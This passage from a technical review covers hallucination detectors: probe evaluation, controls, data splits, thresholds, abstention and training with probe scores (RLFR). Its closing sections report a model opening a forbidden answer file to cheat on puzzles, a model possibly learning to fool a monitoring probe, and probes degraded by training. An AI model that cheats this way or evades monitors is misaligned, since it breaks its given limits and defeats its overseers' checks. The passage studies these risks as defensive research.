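| 20% | 144 of 200 | 80 | 144 of 224 (64%) |
| 50% | 360 of 500 | 50 | 360 of 410 (88%) |

The detector is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 5%, almost three out of four flags are false alarms. For 80% of flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could raise only nine false alarms, a false positive rate of just under 1%. A developer who expects few hallucinations should therefore also ask for recall at a 1% false positive rate.

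Hallucination rates vary widely across models and tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues list figures for RAGTruth in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 4% of its answers to questions and Llama-2 7B in 86% of its descriptions of businesses. The small models in *HalluScan* had a rate of 2.5% on multiple-choice commonsense questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. A detector's precision depends on this rate, so its precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to its precision in use.

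A fixed threshold can also fail when the base rate changes. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes in *Grounding Probes* had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.74 to 0.76 on all test responses. On responses from the two models with base rates near 10%, F1 fell to about 0.40.

### Controls that a detector should beat

A detector may have a high AUROC because it tracks something other than whether answers are true. Answer length is the first thing to check, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that it could rival published detectors. *Grounding Probes* reports that on RAGTruth, length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 for answers to questions but only about 0.5 for the other two tasks. A detector with an AUROC of 0.72 on the questions would therefore barely improve on length alone.

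The wording of the answers can be another shortcut, especially in paired examples. As a control, *PARALLAX* used a score based on the words that the hallucinated and reference answers share. Without any hidden states, this score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The score has an unfair advantage because it uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would be a fairer comparison.

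Two further controls are token probability and a probe that sees only the question, which can detect difficult questions but not wrong answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, measured both on answers that the models had generated themselves. Their main probe reads the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are some of the AUROC values:

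| Model and dataset | Token probability | Question-only probe | Probe on the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The token-probability score is the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer. The probe scores higher than both controls in every row, but on Llama's trivia answers it leads token probability by only 0.04. On Mistral's trivia answers, a probe without access to the answer achieves about three-quarters of the full probe's improvement over guessing. Roy and colleagues likewise found that, where probes worked, the signal was available before the model wrote anything.

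Comparing several answers to the same question is a stricter test, because a detector that only recognises difficult questions would give them all the same score. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from Mistral and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions, mainly those where the model didn't favour the correct answer, so the probe must detect something about the answer itself.

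The last control repeats the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels. The AUROC should be close to 0.5; Lee and colleagues got 0.500 ± 0.003. A clearly higher value points to a fault in the procedure, such as using test labels to choose a layer. Passing this control doesn't rule out shortcuts like length, because shuffling also destroys the link between length and the labels.

### Splitting the data

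Suppose a dataset has ten questions about Marie Curie and the model gets eight of them wrong. A random split would probably put some in the training set and some in the test set. A probe could then learn that her name goes with the label "hallucinated" and score well on the test questions without assessing the answers. There are three stricter ways to split the data:

- **By question.** All answers to a question, and all paraphrases of it, go into the same set. The probe can't succeed by recognising a question from its training data.
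- **By entity.** All questions about the same person, place or work stay together. If one question mentions both Marie and Pierre Curie, the questions about each of them belong in the same set.
- **By topic.** The probe trains on subjects such as history and sport and is then tested on medicine. This also measures how well it copes with distribution shift.

A variation on shuffled labels can check for entity leakage. The tester gives all answers about an entity the same random label. If a probe trained on these labels scores well above 0.5 on the test set, it is recognising entities that occur in both the training and test sets.

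When a dataset has several generators (the models that wrote the answers), leaving one out of training is also worthwhile. *Grounding Probes* did this, including a version in which no test prompt appeared in the training data, and estimated the drop in AUROC at about 0.02.

### The 2025 out-of-distribution study

Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors can take a shortcut on RAGTruth by recognising the task instead of checking the answer. The dataset has three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. They wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.712, while three published methods scored between 0.704 and 0.746. A detector that reads hidden states could easily learn this shortcut,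 since a linear probe identified the business-description prompts perfectly.

Separate results for each task remove the advantage. The following AUROC values are for Llama-2 7B. ReDeEP estimates how much the model relies on the document and how much on its memory:

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
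| Task type only | 0.712 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.514 |

The last column shows how well the detectors transfer to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models wrote their own answers, and Llama-3 70B labelled them by comparing them with reference answers. All the detectors performed close to chance, and transfer in the opposite direction was no better.

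ReDeEP also scored 0.516 when the researchers tuned it on SQuAD itself, so poor transfer doesn't explain its low score. The logistic regression reached 0.686 when trained on SQuAD but lost almost all of that when trained on RAGTruth.

The second qualification is that the AUROC for some classifiers seems to come from their yes-or-no decisions instead of their scores. For the logistic regression, the AUROC and the recall are often the same number, such as 0.7000 for Llama-3 8B on SQuAD. A classifier on sparse features had an AUROC of exactly 0.5000 in five of six transfer tests between tasks, in which it flagged every answer. Suppose two supported answers score 0.6 and 0.7 and two hallucinated ones score 0.8 and 0.9. The scores rank them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four, and an AUROC based on those decisions is 0.5.

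SAPLMA's results don't show this pattern, but it still reached only 0.552 on SQuAD. The study is therefore strong evidence that thresholds don't transfer, and somewhat weaker evidence that the ranking disappears.

RAGTruth has another shortcut, because its six generators have very different hallucination rates. From the rates that Dubanowska and colleagues list, we can calculate the AUROC of a rule that knows which model wrote a response but doesn't read it:

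| Task | Generator only | Probes in *Grounding Probes* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about 0.73 | 0.858–0.870 |
| Summaries | about 0.78 | 0.770–0.838 |
| Business descriptions | about 0.85 | 0.861–0.880 |
| All tasks (generator and task known) | about 0.84 | 0.879–0.894 |

The estimates are approximate, since the test set has a lower overall hallucination rate than these figures imply. Even so, a probe that recognised the style of weaker models could achieve much of the reported performance. Performance drops only slightly when a generator is left out of training, which is evidence against this explanation, although three of the six generators are Llama-2 models that may write alike. A score for a single task and a single generator is the most informative.

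### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia, films, mathematics, common sense, film-review sentiment and other tasks. The probes had little advantage in AUROC over token probability on the same data, although most of their scores were above chance (0.5).

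The method favoured the probes in two ways. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset, which a developer facing new data couldn't do. They also reported the higher of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked every answer backwards would have scored 1. The weak results are more convincing because the probes had these advantages.

Probes did transfer between some datasets that require similar skills. They transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which all test recall of facts, and among several commonsense datasets. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of one universal signal. Using paired examples, Lee and colleagues similarly found that the directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12.

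### Why the results disagree

Studies of transfer change different things between training and testing:

| Study | What changed | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | dataset and source of labels | human for RAGTruth, LLM judge for SQuAD | close to guessing |
| Orgad and colleagues | dataset and often the skill | mostly automatic comparison with reference answers | rarely better than token probability |
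| Obeso and colleagues | subject, from general facts to health | same LLM labeller with web search | almost no loss |
| *Grounding Probes* | generator | human throughout | loss of about 0.02 |

Transfer worked when the kind of task and the labelling method stayed the same. Changing the subject or generator seems to hurt detection less than changing the skill or what counts as an error. The shared labelling method may also inflate the scores of Obeso and colleagues' probes, because a probe that repeats its labeller's mistakes on the new subject is marked correct.

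The token position may also matter. Dubanowska and colleagues trained their linear probes on the last token, which can be hundreds of words from an error, while Obeso and colleagues scored each entity where it appeared. Researchers could separate these explanations by applying one labelling rule to both datasets, reading the same token positions, and then changing only the subject or only the task.

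In other cases, a detector still ranks answers well within each subject, but its scores shift between subjects. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested two statistics that worked well on most single subjects. When the researchers pooled the subjects, AUROC fell to 0.57 and 0.60 on one level of hallucination. On another level, normalising the scores within each subject raised the pooled AUROC by 40 points to 0.96 for one statistic and by 34 points to 0.89 for the other. These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each result, but they show that pooling can hide a useful signal as well as create a false one.

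The conflict over RAGTruth probably has a simpler cause, which is that *PARALLAX* used only 500 responses, 400 for training and about 100 for testing. The 95% margin of error on that test set is roughly ±0.12, so a detector with a measured AUROC of 0.57 could have a true AUROC of almost 0.7. *Grounding Probes* had 15,090 training responses, and its probe still overfitted until the researchers limited the number of dimensions. One *PARALLAX* probe had 49,164 inputs and only 400 training responses.

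The best probes in *PARALLAX* reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a question-answering dataset of the same size, so a small training set can't fully explain the results on RAGTruth. RAGTruth may need more training data because its answers are longer and more varied. *Grounding Probes* also benefits from differences between tasks and generators. Together, the two results don't show that probes can't solve RAGTruth, or that an AUROC of 0.89 reflects factual checking alone.

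The mix of errors affects the score too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about scientists that Llama-3.1-8B often got wrong even though it could state the relevant facts separately. Three detectors based on internal states had AUROCs of only 0.569 to 0.657. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe identified questions to which a model gave many different answers (0.84 to 0.90) much better than questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). A detector will therefore score higher on a test set made up mostly of guesses than on one with many repeated errors.

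### Reasoning models, agents, languages and model size

*PARALLAX* includes two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised probes had a mean AUROC of 0.879 on HaluBench across all 12 of the paper's models. Given Althoubi's results, a tester should report results for reasoning models separately and state whether the probe reads the reasoning, the final answer or both.

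None of the four transfer studies in the table above tests an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools. *Grounding Probes* mentions a detector by Kovács and colleagues (2026) that covers code and tool output, which partly fills this gap. An agent may claim that a program passed its tests when the log records a failure, so the labels should come from the log. All steps from one run should go in the same part of the split, because an early error can cause many later ones.

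Tests in other languages need their own labels and base rates. Brzezinka's familiarity probes varied in meaning between models even within Polish, so a good result on English trivia is weak evidence that a detector will work on a Polish chatbot.

Lee and colleagues tested 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on paired examples and found that AUROC rose with model size, to nearly 0.98. They consider the result unverified above 400 billion parameters. *Simple Factuality Probes* tested a probe for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on generated biographies, where it scored only 0.758. Outside researchers studying closed frontier models can only probe an open model that reads the finished text, as *Grounding Probes* does.

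### A failed detector or a failed test

A poor score doesn't always mean that the detector is bad, and a good one can come from a faulty test. These checks help to tell the difference:

1. **Shuffled labels score well above 0.5.** The test leaks information. Fix the split or the code before drawing any conclusion.
2. **A rule that ignores the answer scores almost as well as the detector.** The data contain a shortcut. Repeat the test within one task, one generator and a narrow range of answer lengths.
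3. **Human annotators often disagree with the labels.** Correct a sample of labels and score the detector again.
4. **The confidence interval includes both 0.5 and a useful score.** The test set is too small to decide.
5. **The software differs from the training setup.** In *Grounding Probes*, accidentally using the wrong numeric precision lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.
6. **AUROC holds up but recall or calibration collapses.** The threshold has failed. Reset it with labelled answers from the new setting.
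7. **The detector also fails when trained on the target data.** The problem isn't transfer. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers trained and tested on the same subject averaged 0.783 overall but only 0.585 on finding vulnerable code.
8. **The test passes the first five checks, but the detector doesn't beat token probability.** The detector has failed for this use.

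## Using detector scores to flag, abstain and retrain

Even a detector that passes its tests only produces a score, so the developer must decide how high the score has to be before the system responds, and how it should respond. The system can warn the reader, withhold the answer or look for evidence. The developer can also use the scores to retrain the model.

### Setting a threshold from costs

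Let C_m be the cost of a missed hallucination and C_f the cost of a false alarm. If an item has a probability p of being hallucinated, accepting it costs p × C_m on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_f. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing a hallucination is five times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is a hallucination probability of 1/6, or about 0.17. This threshold requires calibrated scores. Without them, the developer can compare several thresholds by counting misses and false alarms on labelled data and adjusting the counts to the hallucination rate expected in use.

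The table does this for the 15 invented scores that illustrated AUROC in the first section. A miss costs 5 and a false alarm costs 1:

| Threshold | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Cost on the 15 items | Cost per 1,000 items if 5% are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 11 | 195 |
| 0.36 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 7 | 240 |
| 0.21 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 475 |

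The lowest threshold gives the smallest total penalty for errors on the test items, a third of which are hallucinated, but the largest when only 5% are. At the 5% rate, flagging nothing would give a penalty of 250 per 1,000 items, which is lower than the penalty from using a detector with a threshold of 0.21.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does with the flagged claim. Highlighting a true claim may take a few seconds of the reader's time, whereas abstaining by mistake withholds a correct answer. The same system can therefore use a low threshold for highlighting and a higher one for abstaining.

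### Highlighting and further checks

Highlighting leaves the answer intact and lets the reader judge it. In a legal answer shown by Obeso and colleagues, tokens with scores of 0.4 or more have a yellow background that gets stronger as the score rises. The highlighted text includes the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego".

A good AUROC does not show that highlights improve people's judgement. Readers may start to ignore highlights after too many false alarms, or assume that unmarked text is correct. The second mistake would be serious, since even the best probes miss many hallucinated entities. A developer could test this by giving one group of readers the highlights, another plain text and a third randomly placed highlights. The comparison should count both the false claims that readers accept and the true ones they reject. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether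 people read more carefully when text is highlighted, regardless of where the highlights fall.

A high score can also start a search for evidence, and concept scores might eventually help the system choose between this and other remedies. Searching every answer is expensive, so a cheap probe can select the answers that go to a slower checker. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $0.20 per answer and catches 80% of hallucinated answers. If each missed one costs $10, the check pays for itself when

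p > 0.20 / (0.8 × 10) = 0.025

where p is the probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The calculation ignores the checker's own false alarms. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, suggest a similar division of work, with a more expensive verifier for cases in which a probe has low confidence.

### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. A LoRA probe scored each token as the model wrote it. If any token scored above the threshold, the system stopped and returned an abstention such as "I don't know".

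Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lower thresholds made the system attempt fewer questions but raised its accuracy on the ones it attempted. The same pattern appeared in every model tested.

Obeso and colleagues report that meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers, which would leave at most 12 per 100 questions. They consider this impractical when users expect a system to be both accurate and helpful. However, SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, and the trade-off could be better on questions the model usually gets right.

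Stopping at the first high score works even less well for long answers, because each additional entity can trigger a false alarm. If an answer contains 42 supported entities and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of finishing without one is 0.9⁴² ≈ 1%, assuming the errors are independent. It makes more sense to correct the doubtful claim and continue.

Training can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues noticed, in informal examples, that some LoRA probes trained with little regularisation made the model more likely to admit uncertainty. Researchers at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, have deliberately trained for such a change.

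### How RLFR trains a model with probe scores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Rewarding accuracy takes a lot of work because someone or something has to check each claim. Prasad and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), replaces most of that checking with probes.

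Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, first wrote answers to about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, found nearly 5 million entities in these answers and checked them with web search. It labelled 65.5% supported and 22.9% not supported, and found too little information to judge the rest. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts.

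Four probes were trained on these labels. One locates entities, another estimates whether each entity is hallucinated, and the other two assess whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. All four are small neural networks with attention, so they are more complex than the linear probes described earlier.

Training then repeats these steps:

1. Gemma writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answers. The probes read its hidden states and select entities with a hallucination score of at least 0.7.
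3. In a separate context, the model in training must maintain, correct or retract each selected claim. It produces 32 attempts per claim.
4. The frozen copy processes the attempts, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. The original Gemma also acts as a judge, and attempts that are unreadable or too vague get no reward or a small penalty.
5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same claim. It makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

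Suppose Gemma has written that Marie Curie married in 1898. One attempt corrects the year to 1895 and gets a reward of 0.9, while another changes it to 1896 and gets 0.2. With only these two attempts, the average reward is 0.55, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

Correcting a claim is harder than retracting it. Before training, only 14.7% of Gemma's graded corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of its retractions withdrew the right claim. A model could therefore earn rewards easily by retracting everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for a retraction at about two-thirds of the maximum for a correction. They also adjusted the retraction reward during training to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions.

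A model can learn to correct factual errors using its own hidden states. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the research, suggests this works because a model may hold information about the truth of a claim without using it when it writes. One possible reason is that the model isn't certain the user wants facts rather than fiction.

The probes made training much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. (Goodfire's summary gives about $2,500 for the whole training run, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.)

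### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new LongFact++ prompts about biographies, medicine, law and academic citations. When a probe flags a claim, the model adds a correction or retraction right after it and continues. In one example, the model writes that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, adds "actually, let me check that", and changes the number to 7.

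The reported reduction is

1 − (G + A − R) / G₀

- G₀ is the number of hallucinated entities per answer from the original model.
- G is the number per answer from the trained system.
- A is the number of false alarms after which the model changed or withdrew a supported claim.
- R is the number of hallucinations that it successfully corrected or retracted.

The paper's results, averaged over three runs, are G₀ = 17.5, G = 9.6, A = 0.9 and R = 3.1. This leaves G + A − R = 7.4 hallucinations per answer, 58% fewer than G₀.

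Only 10 percentage points of this reduction remain when the probes are switched off. The trained model then writes 15.8 hallucinated entities per answer, compared with 17.5 before training. The other 48 points depend on running the probes as the model answers. Of these, 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that follows, since an early correction can prevent claims that would have built on the error. The other 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

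The controls show how much each part contributes:

| System | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Original model with probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on graded corrections and retractions, with the same probes | 39% |
| RLFR, one attempt per flagged claim | 57% |
| RLFR, best of 32 attempts | 58% |
| RLFR, with corrections recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| RLFR, without probes at answer time | 10% |

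More than half of the reduction therefore requires no training, and choosing the best of 32 attempts adds little. The fine-tuning result comes from one run, while the others are averages of three, but it is still good evidence that reinforcement learning adds something beyond the labelled examples.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the trained model simply made fewer claims. It made 63.4 claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, which accounts for only a small part of the reduction in hallucinations. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

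The 58% success rate counts retractions as well as corrections. The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations in the final system's answers. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

Training also made the model worse at defending true claims. When a probe wrongly flagged a supported claim, the original model stood by it about 38% of the time, but the trained model never did, probably because the reward rules give points for good corrections and retractions but none for maintaining a claim. The formula includes the damage from these false alarms, at about one per answer, but it may give less weight to losing a true fact than readers would. The text broke down in roughly another 3% of answers. In one, the model began to discuss a real Supreme Court case, then denied knowing it and kept retracting its own statements.

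Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini wrongly rejects certain obscure facts, the probes can learn that mistake, the model can learn to avoid those facts, and its score will then improve. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand, but a separate human-graded test would be stronger evidence. The Gemini-graded test also counts only entities labelled "not supported" as hallucinations, so replacing a false claim with one that Gemini can't verify would improve the result.

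### Does training on a probe's score make it unreliable?

The main objection to RLFR is that a model may learn to get better scores from the probe without becoming more accurate. It could change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects errors, or write text that scores highly for reasons other than accuracy.

A formula in Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separates these two possibilities. Let s be the probe's score for a text and π the probability that the model writes it. In simplified form, the change in weights that raises the average score fastest is

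∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log π] + E[∇s]

Here ∇ stands for the effect of small changes in the model's weights, and E is an average over the texts the model writes. The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second term changes the hidden states for a given text so that the same words score higher. RLFR uses only the first term, because the probe reads a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed.

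This prevents the model from raising its reward by altering its own hidden states, but it could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this wasn't the main effect:

- Gemini's grades improved along with the probe scores. With one attempt per claim and no insertion, the share of detected hallucinations that the model corrected rose from about 4% to 17%, and the share it retracted rose from 13% to 36%.
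- The reward probes worked about equally well on hidden states from the trained model and from the original.
- The hallucination probes caught about 61% of the trained model's errors without insertion, compared with 62% before training.

The third result is weaker evidence because training didn't reward the model for changing those probes' scores. Gemini's grades would also share any biases the probes have. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

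An earlier version of the project used Gemma's written judgements as the reward, and the model began to hallucinate more. The researchers attribute this to the judge's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad ones. The experiment was too expensive to repeat with the final method, but it shows why a reward needs to be accurate before anyone trains on it.

Fel and colleagues later tested the objection more directly. Their study is also from Goodfire and shares several authors with the RLFR paper, so it isn't an independent replication. It covers cheating and harmful answers, not hallucination.

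In the cheating experiment, Qwen3.5-9B solved arithmetic puzzles with access to an answer file it had been told not to open. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated the cheating, but subtracting a random direction's score did not.

The original probe's reliability then depended on how training had used the score. These are the results for both experiments:

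| Test of the probe | Before training | Score used only as a reward | Training also acts directly on the hidden states | New probe after direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

These results support the decision to use the score only as a reward. They also suggest that a probe can fail while the hidden states still contain the information, and that training a new probe then restores detection. After 400 updates of direct training on one model, the original harmfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

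But a frozen copy doesn't protect the quality of the text. When Fel and colleagues continued training with its scores as the reward, the model began to write long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they weren't harmful. The equivalent in RLFR would be a vague retraction that scores well on the probe but doesn't help the reader. The checks for readable and specific text reduce that risk but don't remove it.

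A developer who trains on probe scores should have people grade new answers during training, and stop if the scores keep improving but the human grades don't. They should also test the original probe on the trained model's answers, and train a new probe if the original has become less accurate.

### Practical use and closed models

The systems built by Obeso et al. and Prasad et al. are research demonstrations. Obeso et al. state that their probes aren't reliable enough for production. Goodfire has published a viewer for sample answers. Prasad et al. cite studies that combine low-compute probes with more capable language models for other purposes, such as detecting high-stakes conversations. Those studies can help guide system design, but they don't show that hallucination probes are accurate enough for the same role.

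RLFR requires access to a model's weights, so users of a closed model can't apply it. They can still run the model's finished answers through an open-weight model with a hallucination probe. Detection was weak in the earlier tests on GPT-4o-mini, so the safest use of the probe's score is to decide which claims to check first against a document or search results.

The user can also send a flagged claim back to the closed model, preferably with the evidence, and ask the model to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The 31% reduction for the original Gemma shows that this kind of loop can help without retraining. In that experiment, however, the probes used Gemma's own hidden states, and the corrections appeared while Gemma was still writing. Because 26 of the 31 points came from the corrections' effect on the text that followed, a closed model that revises a finished answer would miss most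 of the benefit.
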